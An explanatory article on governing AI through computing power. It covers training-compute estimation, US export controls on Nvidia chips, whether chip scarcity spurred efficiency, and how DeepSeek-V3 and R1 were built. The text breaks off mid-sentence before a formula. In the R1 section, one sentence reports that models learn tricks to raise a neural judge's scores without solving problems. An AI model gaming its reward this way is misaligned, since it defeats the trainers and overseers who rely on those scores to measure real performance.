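# Compute scarcity, algorithmic efficiency and the governance of AI through computing power

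## How computing power became a means of overseeing AI

Compute governance is the oversight of artificial intelligence through the chips on which AI systems run. Governments practise it by restricting who may buy advanced chips, attaching legal duties to models above a set amount of computation, and requiring the owners of large data centres to report what they have. These measures rely on a link between the computation a developer can obtain and what its models can do. The link shifts over time because developers keep finding ways to reach the same result with less computation. Some critics of the restrictions argue that a shortage of chips drives developers to find these efficiencies. Their argument requires evidence that efficiency improved and separate evidence that scarcity caused the improvement.

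### Counting computation

AI systems use computing power, or compute, at two stages. Training compute is the total number of operations a developer uses to produce a model, mostly to adjust its parameters (the numbers that store what the model has learned) on a large body of text. Inference compute is the number of operations used when users and providers run the finished model. Both are measured in FLOPs, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers.

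For language models a short rule gives the training figure. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, counted the operations for a single token, which is a word or a piece of one. The model multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result, so a forward pass costs about two operations per parameter. To learn from the token, the training program must also run a backward pass that works out how each parameter should change, at about twice the cost. Two plus four makes six:

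training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP. Running it needs only the forward pass, about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10¹³ FLOP. The training run uses as much compute as three billion such answers, a number that a popular service can pass quickly. Users can also use more compute per question by letting a model reason at length or try several times. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) sets inference compute at 2 × parameters × attempts, so a model half the size can try twice as often with the same compute.

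The rule counts only active parameters, meaning those used for a given token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a small part of the network, so Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page of a research group that keeps a large database of AI models, counts only that part. A model with 100 billion parameters that uses 10 billion for any one token takes the same 6 × 10²² FLOP as the smaller model above. The rule works less well for less regular designs. The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with a module that runs only once per chunk of text, for which the developers counted operations directly instead.

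When a developer publishes neither figure, outsiders can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the training time, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed actually reached. For example, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's ImageGPT took 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, based on the equivalent of one Nvidia V100 chip running for about 2,500 days and assuming 30 percent of peak speed. Even Epoch AI's most confident estimates can be off by up to a factor of three in either direction, so outsiders often cannot tell whether a model near a legal compute threshold has crossed it.

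To account for the quality of the methods, which these counts omit, researchers use effective compute. Epoch AI defines it as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain over older methods. If this year's methods need a fifth of the computation that a reference year's methods needed, a run of 6 × 10²² FLOP amounts to 3 × 10²³ in effective compute. Using a single multiplier is a simplification because it assumes that an improvement saves the same proportion of computation in small and large runs, which Epoch AI gives reasons to doubt.

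### Why chips are easier to govern than ideas

Compute is one of three technical ingredients of AI, along with data and algorithms. In February 2024, nineteen authors at OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities made the fullest case for regulating compute in particular. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that the computation behind notable models had doubled about every six months since 2010, then lists four properties of compute that data and algorithms lack.

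Large amounts of compute are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips, Nvidia's leading product at the time, draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Compute is also excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and two users cannot use the same capacity at once. Neither is true of a published algorithm, and Sastry and colleagues cite the United States government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption method. Chips are quantifiable, since an inspector can count them and look up their speed. Finally, very few firms design and make them. In 2024 Nvidia held over 90 percent of the market for data-centre AI chip design, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produced the large majority of the most advanced chips, and TSMC depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

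Proponents of overseeing AI through computing power acknowledge its limits. Satellites can locate a data centre but can't show what its machines are computing. A single copy of a trained model runs on modest hardware, so small-scale use largely escapes oversight. Training compute is also only a rough proxy for what a model can do, and it becomes less accurate as algorithms improve.

### Three levers

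Export controls ban the sale of advanced chips across borders or require a license for it. They rely on excludability and concentration, since a government with authority over a few firms can deny chips to a whole country.

Compute thresholds impose duties on developers based on how much computation went into a model. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required American companies to notify the government of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and to share the results of safety tests. The example model above would fall short of the general threshold by a factor of about 1,700. No publicly known model had crossed it when Sastry and colleagues wrote. Epoch AI identifies Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, as the first to do so, and projected about 30 such models by the start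 of 2027. President Trump had revoked the order by the time Grok-3 appeared, but thresholds remain elsewhere, notably in the European Union's AI Act. Fixed thresholds become less effective as training methods improve. If methods become ten times more efficient, a capability that once took 10²⁶ operations takes 10²⁵, and a developer can reach it without triggering the notification requirement.

To monitor the machines themselves, the same executive order required companies to report any cluster with a capacity above 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster at that threshold would take about 12 days at full speed to perform 10²⁶ operations, or 23 to 39 days at the 30 to 50 percent of peak that Epoch AI considers typical. The order also required cloud providers to identify foreign customers who rent capacity for very large training runs.

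*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) extends the idea to treaties. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras, or check a chip's location by measuring how fast it responds to servers around the world. A data centre would record how its chip-hours were used and show that too few were unaccounted for to complete a prohibited training run. Most of these techniques still needed years of development. Scher and Thiergart name algorithmic progress and distributed training among the core difficulties. Distributed training spreads one run over many sites, so inspectors might have to monitor quite small data centres.

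### United States chip controls, 2022 to 2025

Export controls have the longest record of the three. In September 2022 the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, announced that the United States would no longer settle for being a couple of generations ahead of China in technologies such as chips and would seek "as large of a lead as possible" (The Wire China, 2025). The first broad rule followed within weeks. The sequence below draws mainly on the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

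| Date | United States action | Main Nvidia AI chip on offer to China afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 | Licence requirement for the most advanced AI chips, including the A100 and H100 | A800, H800 |
| October 2023 | New technical tests, which catch the A800 and H800 | H20 |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory; 140 more firms on the trade blacklist | H20 |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme (rescinded in May) | H20 |
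| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | None without a licence |
| July–August 2025 | Reversal: H20 sales allowed, with 15 percent of proceeds going to the government | H20, under licence |
| December 2025 | President Trump announces H200 sales in return for a 25 percent payment | H200, under licence from January 2026 |

Nvidia made the H800 to meet the 2022 rule's limit on interconnect, the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. The rule covered processing power as well, and its interconnect limit was 600 gigabytes per second. Stratechery's *China Chips and Moore's Law* reports that Nvidia reduced the speed to 400, from 600 on the A100 and 900 on the H100, to produce the A800 and the H800. Slower links are a handicap in training, where thousands of chips must keep sharing intermediate results, but the chips' own processing power stayed about the same. Nvidia shipped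 hundreds of thousands of the two models to China, according to SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip industry.

In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the interconnect test and based its controls on a chip's total performance, its performance per unit of area, and whether the maker designed or marketed it for data centres. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the test of performance per area was meant to cover weaker data-centre chips, which a buyer could combine in greater numbers, without also covering obsolete ones. CSET pointed out at the time that the new rule still let Chinese companies rent controlled chips from foreign cloud providers.

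Nvidia responded with the H20, a version of the H100 with fewer working cores but fast memory. Its processing power was lower by a factor of 6.7, which makes training slow and expensive. The H20 remained useful for running models because inference depends more on how quickly a chip can read from memory. Washington was undecided about the chip for much of 2025. It introduced a licence requirement in April, and Nvidia announced in July that deliveries would resume (Caixin Global, 2025).

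The H200, an H100 with more and better memory, exceeds the performance threshold almost tenfold. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), officials review applications to export the chip to China and decide case by case. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), the administration collects a 25 percent import tariff on the chips when they pass through the United States for a security review.

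How scarce chips are in China depends heavily on US export decisions. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), published by IFP, a Washington think tank that argued against the sales, estimated that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would obtain 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China. With unrestricted H200 sales, it would obtain between 1.2 and 6.7 times as much. Beijing has also caused some of the shortage. IFP reports that Chinese regulators banned imports of the H20 and another chip that Nvidia had downgraded for China, ostensibly to promote domestic suppliers. American law may therefore be only part of the reason a Chinese developer uses compute sparingly.

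### Scarcity as spur and as brake

The induced-innovation hypothesis in economics, which goes back to John Hicks's *The Theory of Wages* (1932), holds that when an input becomes more expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Applied to AI, it predicts that developers cut off from chips will improve their efficiency faster than before and faster than well-supplied rivals. It also predicts that their improvements will address their particular shortages. A laboratory with slow interconnects should find ways to send less data between chips, and one short of memory should find ways to store less.

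The opposing hypothesis is that compute is an input to research itself. Developers discover better methods largely by trying them, which requires chips. Sastry and colleagues note that more compute lets researchers run more experiments to validate their ideas. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, compares the work to chemistry, where most mixtures fail but still use up material. Some improvements may also help only in large runs, so a small laboratory gains little from them or never notices them. If this hypothesis is right, developers with limited compute should find fewer new methods, adopt more of other people's, and fall further behind as their existing chips age.

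Both hypotheses can hold at once, because a shortage of compute can shift a laboratory's research towards efficiency and still reduce the number of efficiency discoveries it makes. If a laboratory can run a tenth as many experiments as its rival but devotes three times as large a share of them to saving compute, it will make about three tenths as many efficiency discoveries, assuming the experiments are equally fruitful. Readers of its papers would still see a group preoccupied with efficiency and might well credit the shortage with its discoveries.

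This weakens one of RAND's arguments. Lin and Heim reason that if less compute drove better innovation, start-ups with few chips would lead the field, and they do not. That is evidence against the simple claim that scarcity spurs innovation, but laboratories with little compute may still put a larger share of their effort into efficiency. Start-ups also differ from the largest companies in staff, data and money. The same commentary cites Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, who called the chip embargo his company's main constraint. Supporters of either hypothesis can use the remark, since a shortage must constrain a company before it can push it to innovate.

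Better evidence would start with an estimate of how fast efficiency would have improved anyway. RAND estimates that, over the long run, the required compute halves every eight months. At that pace, a model that matches a 13-month-old rival on a third of the compute is exactly on trend, and its efficiency needs no special explanation. This baseline is uncertain, however, because the estimates that Epoch AI collected range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, and whether a gain looks unusual depends on which estimate is used.

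Comparing developers partly avoids this problem. If well-supplied laboratories made the same efficiency gains in the same years, scarcity was not necessary for those gains. Lin and Heim point to the small, cheap models that OpenAI and Anthropic built without facing an embargo. But leading American companies publish little about their methods, so they may be privately using techniques that appear only in Chinese papers. Efficiency gains tied to a specific handicap, such as the H800's slow links, are stronger evidence that scarcity mattered, because an unconstrained developer has less reason to look for them.

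The remaining check is whether the shortage of processing power came before the efficiency gains. The 2022 rule restricted little for Chinese buyers apart from interconnect speed. The deep cut in processing power came in late 2023, and stockpiles delayed its effect further; DeepSeek had bought 10,000 A100 chips before any restriction applied. Efficiency gains made before the shortage set in can hardly be a response to it. They could still be a response to slow links, limited money, or an expectation that conditions would worsen, and dates alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

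### What greater efficiency does to the distribution of capabilities

Greater efficiency, whatever its cause, changes who can build which AI systems. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes this change with two functions. An investment of *i* dollars buys *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*) operations, and those operations yield performance *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*). Cheaper hardware raises the first function and better algorithms raise the second, so the performance a given sum can buy, *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)), rises from year to year.

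The same rise has two consequences. First, it lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect, since more and more developers can afford a given capability. Second, it raises the performance that a given budget can buy. This is the performance effect, and it benefits everyone, including those already ahead.

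If methods become ten times as efficient, a developer with 10²⁴ FLOP can do what used to take 10²⁵, and one with 10²⁶ can do what would have taken 10²⁷, which nobody had reached. The second developer still has a hundredfold lead. In the 2020 fit by Kaplan and colleagues, a language model's prediction error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so a hundredfold lead lowers the error by about 21 percent, however much compute the two developers have. Later work revised the fit, and nobody can tell from such a percentage which tasks a model will master.

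The access effect matters most for fixed dangers, such as help with building a biological weapon, and a fixed compute threshold will in time miss developers who have that capability. Because of the performance effect, the largest spenders will probably be the first to encounter unfamiliar dangers. Pilz and colleagues conclude that supervising those few companies addresses the most severe risks at least for a time, and that the time before others catch up can be used to prepare defences. Export controls act on the gap between rivals, which greater efficiency does not close as long as both sides benefit equally.

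That condition often does not hold. Leaders may keep their best methods secret, which widens the gap. The gap narrows in tasks where performance has a ceiling. Classifiers of handwritten digits, for example, passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, and extra compute has barely improved them since. When a leader publishes a model's parameters, other developers can skip the training run and need only enough compute for inference.

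## DeepSeek-V3 and the restricted H800 chip

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI developer that the hedge fund High-Flyer spun off in May 2023. In December 2024 it released DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight language model that anyone can download and run. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training the model on 2,048 H800s, the chips whose links Nvidia had slowed to comply with the American rule of October 2022. On standard tests V3 came close to two leading models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though it trailed both on factual questions in English. DeepSeek put the cost of training at $5.576 million. Many commentators concluded that the controls had made Chinese engineers more efficient.

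The H800 allows a fairly precise test of that idea because its limitations are known. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the company's engineers, describes how the chips were connected. Eight of them share a server, or node, and exchange data over NVLink, which on the H800 runs at less than half the H100's speed. Between nodes, data travels over a network called InfiniBand at 50 gigabytes per second per chip. The H800 has the same memory as the H100 and does the arithmetic needed for AI training just as fast. A method developed in response to the restriction should therefore reduce traffic between chips. Savings in memory or arithmetic would have been just as useful to a developer with H100s, although a developer that can't buy more chips has an extra reason to look for them.

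### Memory: multi-head latent attention

A language model writes one token at a time, using a mechanism called attention to draw on all the earlier tokens. Each of the model's many attention heads computes two lists of numbers for every token: a key, which determines how relevant the token is to later ones, and a value, which is the information it passes on. The software keeps the keys and values in memory to avoid recomputing them. This key-value cache grows with the length of the text, and the chip has to read all of it to produce each new token, so its arithmetic units are idle much of the time.

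Multi-head latent attention shrinks the cache by storing a compressed version. If *h* is the model's internal representation of a token, the model computes a short vector *c*, from which it can rebuild the keys *k* and values *v* of every head:

*c* = *W*₁*h*,  *k* = *W*₂*c*,  *v* = *W*₃*c*

The model learns the three matrices *W* during training, so *c* comes to hold the information the heads use. The cache stores only *c* and one small extra key that records the token's position. In V3 this is 576 numbers in each of 61 layers, or about 70 kilobytes per token at two bytes a number. Zhao and colleagues compare V3 with two dense models, which use all their parameters for every token.

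| Model | Parameters (active per token) | Training operations per token | Cache per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion (37 billion) | 250 billion | 70 KB |
| Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion (all) | 394 billion | 328 KB |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion (all) | 2,448 billion | 516 KB |

For a text of 100,000 tokens, V3 needs 7 gigabytes of cache and the Llama model needs 52.

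DeepSeek introduced the method in its previous model, V2, in May 2024. This was after the 2022 rule, but that rule did not restrict the H800's memory. The method's origin also does not suggest a response to the rule. In a July 2024 interview translated by the newsletter ChinaTalk (*Deepseek*), DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that a young researcher had reviewed how attention mechanisms had evolved and thought of designing an alternative. A team then spent months getting it to work. Meta, which faced no export rule, was also reducing the size of the cache. Its Llama model uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values.

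### Arithmetic: many small experts and 8-bit numbers

V3's largest saving in arithmetic comes from its mixture-of-experts design, which puts most of the parameters in small sub-networks called experts. DeepSeek calls them fine-grained because they are smaller and more numerous than in earlier designs, which lets a token combine several specialised ones. A typical layer has 256 routed experts and one shared expert that every token passes through. For each token, a routing step scores the 256 routed experts and picks the highest eight. As a result, V3 uses 5.5 percent of its parameters for a given token and took about a tenth as much arithmetic to train as the Llama model.

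Such a model runs badly if the routing step favours a few experts, because the chips that hold them become overloaded while other chips sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, which can make the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a bias that is added to its routing score. After every training step, the software lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underloaded ones by a fixed amount. The bias affects which experts a token goes to but not how much weight their outputs receive.

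Mixture-of-experts is older than the export controls. DeepSeek's engineers cite work from 2017 and 2021, and DeepSeek published its own fine-grained version in early 2024. The design also suits the H800 poorly in one respect, because placing the experts on different chips adds traffic to a system already short of bandwidth. An engineer concerned only with slow links would have had little reason to choose it.

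DeepSeek also did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. This in theory doubles the speed of calculation, and it halves the memory the numbers take up. But an 8-bit format covers a narrow range. Software normally rescales a whole matrix so that its largest entry fits. If that entry is 1,000 and most others are near 0.001, the small ones round to zero. DeepSeek rescaled small groups of numbers separately, so that an outlier reduced precision only within its own group. Each group was 128 numbers for the data passing through the model and a 128-by-128 block for its parameters.

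The hardware was a second source of error. When the chip adds up many 8-bit products, it keeps the running total to only about 14 bits of precision, which produced errors of up to nearly 2 percent in a preliminary test on large matrices. DeepSeek's software therefore moves the partial sums to more precise registers after every 128 elements. The engineers also kept sensitive components, including attention and expert routing, at higher precision. They compared 8-bit with 16-bit training on two smaller models, for about a trillion tokens, and the training loss differed by less than 0.25 percent.

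Low-precision training reduces the load on arithmetic, memory and the links between chips, where sending 8-bit numbers to the experts halves that traffic. But it doesn't seem to be a result of the restriction. Nvidia's software already supported 8-bit training, and V3 was the first large open model to use it. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) write in *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis for the newsletter SemiAnalysis, that leading American laboratories had been training this way for some time.

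### Links between chips: routing limits and DualPipe

DeepSeek's most direct response to the H800's limits was to avoid tensor parallelism during training. In this technique, several chips split a single matrix multiplication and exchange partial results in every layer, usually over NVLink. Zhao and colleagues state that DeepSeek avoided it because it was inefficient at the H800's reduced NVLink speed. Without tensor parallelism, each chip has to hold more data, so the engineers saved memory in other ways, for example by recomputing some intermediate results when needed and by moving a running average of the parameters to the server's ordinary memory.

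DeepSeek also restricted V3's routing step to choosing each token's experts from at most four nodes. Each layer's experts are spread over 64 chips in eight nodes, so without this limit a token's eight experts could lie in eight different nodes, and its data would have to be sent over InfiniBand eight times. With the limit, the data crosses InfiniBand at most four times, once for each node, and NVLink then distributes it within the node.

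DeepSeek's engineers matched this scheme to the H800. They measured usable NVLink speed at 160 gigabytes per second in one direction, 3.2 times that of InfiniBand. In the time one copy of a token takes to reach a node over InfiniBand, NVLink can therefore forward it to about 3.2 experts in that node. Four nodes could thus serve up to 13 experts with no extra communication overhead, and V3 uses only eight. The speed gap between the two kinds of link would be more than twice as wide on an H100, so the best layout might well differ.

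Even so, the chips would have spent about as long exchanging data as computing. DeepSeek's DualPipe schedule overlaps most of the exchange with computation. It builds on pipeline parallelism, in which groups of chips hold successive layers of the model (16 stages in V3's case) and small batches of text move through them. Each batch passes forward through the stages to make predictions and backward to work out how the parameters should change. DualPipe divides each stage's work into four parts: computing attention, sending tokens to the experts, running the experts, and collecting their results. It then pairs the forward work on one batch with the backward work on another, so that one computes while the other's data is in transit. It feeds batches into the pipeline from both ends to keep both kinds of work available.

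If communication takes as long as computation, hiding all of it behind computation can nearly double the speed. DualPipe also shortens the idle periods when the pipeline fills and empties. Suppose a stage takes one unit of time for a forward step, two for a backward step (one of them for updating parameters), and three for an overlapped pair of the two steps. DeepSeek's formulas then give (16 − 1) × (1 + 2) = 45 idle units for a standard 16-stage schedule and (8 − 1) × (3 + 2 − 3) = 14 for DualPipe. In exchange, the chips must store two copies of the parameters, and up to 20 of each chip's processing blocks handle communication instead of running the model.

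DualPipe is only loosely connected to the H800's restrictions, although commentators often cite it as the invention that the chip made necessary. The delay it hides comes mainly from traffic between nodes, which runs over InfiniBand, whereas Nvidia's changes to the H800 affected the NVLink connections inside a node. A developer using H100s with the same network cards would have faced the same bottleneck if it had spread the experts over eight nodes. DeepSeek describes DualPipe as useful even where communication is light. The H800's restrictions clearly ruled out tensor parallelism and shaped the routing. DeepSeek's adjustments to these limits recovered lost performance but gave it no obvious advantage over a developer with unrestricted chips.

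### Compute and cost

V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. Using the rule of six operations per active parameter and token, its main training run, known as pre-training, took

6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek counts 250 billion operations per token, including those for attention over passages of 4,096 tokens, which gives a total of 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Both this total and the earlier estimate are little more than a third of the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold at which the European Union's AI Act adds further duties.

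DeepSeek reports 2.664 million chip-hours for pre-training, or 54 days on 2,048 chips. Dividing the lower estimate of training compute by those chip-hours gives about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip. The H800's peak is roughly 990 trillion in 16-bit arithmetic and twice that in 8-bit, so V3's chips ran at about 35 percent of the 16-bit peak or 17 percent of the 8-bit peak. Those rates are plausible, so the reported chip-hours fit the size of the model and the amount of data, although outsiders can check only the model's size.

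Extending V3 to longer texts took another 119,000 hours, and the final training that turned it into an assistant took 5,000. The total is 2.788 million hours, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

DeepSeek says this figure covers only the official training of V3 and excludes earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. One trial compared 8-bit with 16-bit numbers on a model the size of V2, with 21 billion active parameters. Its two runs, of about a trillion tokens each, would have taken about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP in total, or 8 percent of V3's pre-training compute, to validate one method. The figure also excludes salaries, the purchase of the chips, and the training of a model in DeepSeek's R1 series that supplied data for V3's final training stage.

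### DeepSeek's chips and spending

High-Flyer had been building up hardware for years before V3. In *The Madness of High-Flyer*, an interview with Liang for the Chinese outlet Waves, Yu (2023) reports that the fund spent about 200 million yuan on a first supercomputer with 1,100 chips and 1 billion yuan on a second, which held the 10,000 A100s the fund acquired in 2021. Liang told Yu that the main motive was curiosity about what AI could do.

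Estimates of DeepSeek's later chip holdings conflict. Patel and colleagues estimated that in January 2025 DeepSeek and High-Flyer shared around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, of which about 10,000 were H800s, about 10,000 were H100s and the rest were H20s. They also estimated that the company had spent more than $500 million on chips over its history, with a total investment in servers of $1.6 billion and operating costs of $944 million. The two companies used the machines for trading, serving customers and research. The United States had restricted exports of H100s to China since 2022, so any that DeepSeek held were probably smuggled, although Nvidia described DeepSeek's work as fully compliant with the controls.

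Minutes of a 2026 meeting between Liang and investors suggest a much smaller stock. In *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, Zhang reports for the Chinese news service Yicai that the figure in the minutes is equivalent to about 20,000 H-series chips, most of them delivered in the previous two months. If that is right, DeepSeek had fewer than 10,000 such chips for most of its history and cannot have had all 20,000 H800s and H100s in the earlier estimate. Neither Liang nor the company has confirmed the minutes. Bloomberg reported, in an article carried by Fortune (2026), that DeepSeek had suspended a later funding round partly because online accounts of the meeting had frustrated Liang.

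The size of DeepSeek's stock determines how scarce its compute was. Ten thousand H800s provide 87.6 million chip-hours a year, of which V3's official training would use about 3 percent. The cluster itself was small, though. Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek write that their network design could connect 16,384 chips but that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept them to just over 2,000.

### Ahead of the trend or on it?

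Whether V3 beat the existing trend in efficiency depends on the rival chosen for comparison.

*DeepSeek Ups the Open Weights Ante*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that V3 beat Llama 3.1 405B on key tests after less than a tenth of the chip time. Meta had released that model in July 2024, five months before V3. RAND estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, so five months of progress should save only about a third. Much of the gap reflects Meta's choice to build a dense model when mixture-of-experts was already available, so the comparison is a poor measure of how far V3 had moved beyond the best existing methods.

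In a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had cost "a few $10M's" to train 9 to 12 months earlier. Amodei estimated that the cost of a given capability was falling about fourfold a year, so a model as good as Sonnet should by then be three to four times cheaper. He judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet by an amount equivalent to a factor of two in cost. A V3 that cost an eighth as much as Sonnet would therefore be exactly on trend, and Amodei called the real one "on-trend at best".

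V3's $5.6 million is an eighth of Sonnet's cost if Sonnet cost about $45 million. If Sonnet cost less, V3 was behind the trend. Without the factor of two for quality, the break-even point drops to between $17 million and $22 million, and V3 would probably be ahead of the trend. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on a judgement of quality by Amodei, who heads a competing company and withheld Sonnet's exact cost. The fourfold rate is also his guess, and a slower trend would favour V3 too.

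Patel and colleagues, who had no model of their own to defend, also cite estimates of a fourfold annual gain in efficiency. They note that GPT-4o was seven months old when V3 matched it, and they expected costs to fall another fivefold by the end of 2025. They still credit DeepSeek with reaching this combination of cost and capability first, and with techniques that leading laboratories had not yet achieved. They also believe that some of DeepSeek's training data came from OpenAI's models, which would have made catching up cheaper whatever chips it used. This evidence puts V3 near the trend and possibly somewhat ahead of it, so there is little extra efficiency to attribute to a chip shortage.

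### The dispute over whether the controls had backfired

The argument became public in the last week of January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and American technology shares fell. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be accelerating Chinese progress. It said that companies with plentiful compute feel less pressure to use it well, whereas DeepSeek's engineers knew they could not succeed simply by adding more chips, so they focused on training efficiently. It predicted that China would eventually make its own advanced chips and then have both the hardware and the better algorithms.

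The mechanism is plausible, but Brookings offers little evidence for it beyond V3. It does not examine how fast efficiency was improving elsewhere or which of DeepSeek's methods addressed a restricted feature of the chip. V3's largest reduction in arithmetic came from a design that predates the controls.

Amodei and RAND replied that the controls had hardly constrained DeepSeek yet. Amodei reasoned that if DeepSeek did have 50,000 Hopper chips, its supply was within a factor of two or three of those of the major American AI companies. He attributed its innovations to talented engineers. RAND argued that the H800 was allowed because of a mistake in the 2022 rule, which the Commerce Department recognised within a month but did not correct until October 2023. RAND adds that a properly designed rule would have left DeepSeek with H20s, which are 6.7 times slower at computation. V3's 54 days of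 pre-training would then have taken about a year on the same number of chips, assuming that computing speed was the limiting factor.

If that reply is right and the controls barely constrained DeepSeek, V3 does not show that they failed, but it is also weak evidence of what developers would do under controls that worked. Brookings's argument depends on a severe shortage, but DeepSeek's H800s had full processing power. The engineers' remark about their 2,000-chip cluster is the best evidence that the rules did constrain the training run.

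Other analysts took positions in between. The University of Virginia's *DeepSeek’s Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025) concluded that DeepSeek had exploited gaps and delays in the controls, and also that outside constraints had encouraged innovation in areas that richer companies neglected. The second conclusion roughly matches the engineering if those areas are network scheduling and routing. *Silent Saboteurs*, by Rhodium Group, a research firm that studies China's economy, treated better algorithms as a complement to compute. It expected developers outside China to adopt DeepSeek's techniques and build larger models with them. Rhodium also reported that officials at the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security expected the effect of the controls to become clearer as data centres outside China filled with Nvidia's next generation of chips.

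### Liang Wenfeng on the shortage

Liang's remarks support parts of both arguments. In the 2023 interview with Yu, he associated innovation with abundance. He said innovation was "expensive and inefficient, and sometimes comes with waste", and that cost and efficiency mattered to the poor. He also said research needed more compute than copying because it required many experiments and comparisons.

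By July 2024 he had become more concerned about supply. In the interview that ChinaTalk translated, he said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He also said that the reason for studying new model structures was to get stronger models out of limited resources. This is the clearest statement in either interview that scarcity influenced the choice of research.

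In the same interview, however, Liang estimated that the best Chinese developers needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result. Weaker model structures and training methods doubled the compute they needed, and less efficient use of data doubled it again. By his account, Chinese developers were still trying to catch up in efficiency nearly two years after the first controls. He also said that anyone at DeepSeek could use its training cluster without asking permission, and he credited the company's innovations to young researchers who were free to pursue their own ideas. A laboratory desperately short of chips could hardly have given its staff such free access to them.

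A later comment attributed to Liang fits the induced-innovation hypothesis almost exactly. Momentum Works, a firm that analyses Asia's digital economy, published a translation of answers he is said to have given at the 2026 investor meeting. Asked where Chinese developers might do better than American ones, he named cost, and said that "because they don't have to do it, they don't develop the capability", referring to the Americans. The remark is unconfirmed, and Liang was raising money, so he had every reason to present thrift as an advantage. According to Zhang's account of the minutes, Liang also told the investors that DeepSeek had achieved comparable results with about a twentieth of the leading American companies' compute, that it was still 12 to 18 months behind them, and that every difference in talent, models and applications was ultimately due to computing power.

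## DeepSeek-R1 and V4: better answers from compute spent at use

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. OpenAI had introduced the first such model, o1, four months earlier. Before answering, R1 writes out its working, often thousands of tokens long, trying approaches and correcting mistakes. This uses extra inference compute for every question. R1 solved twice as many problems from a difficult mathematics competition as V3, although the added training took only about 5 percent more chip time. Training compute barely reflects this kind of gain, but serving the longer answers takes many chips, which export controls can limit.

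### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek's version. The engineers started with the pre-trained V3 and gave it problems that software could check by comparing mathematical answers with known solutions or running code against tests. A correct mathematical answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned 0, with a separate reward for setting out the working in the required format. The engineers supplied no worked solutions at this stage. They also decided against using a second neural network to judge the attempts, because models tend to learn tricks that raise such a judge's scores without solving the problem.

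DeepSeek calls its algorithm group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. For each question the model writes a group of *G* answers, 16 in this case. The software then works out how much better or worse each answer did than the rest of its group. If *r*ᵢ is the reward for answer *i*, its advantage is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then adjusts the model to maximise the following quantity, averaged over many questions:

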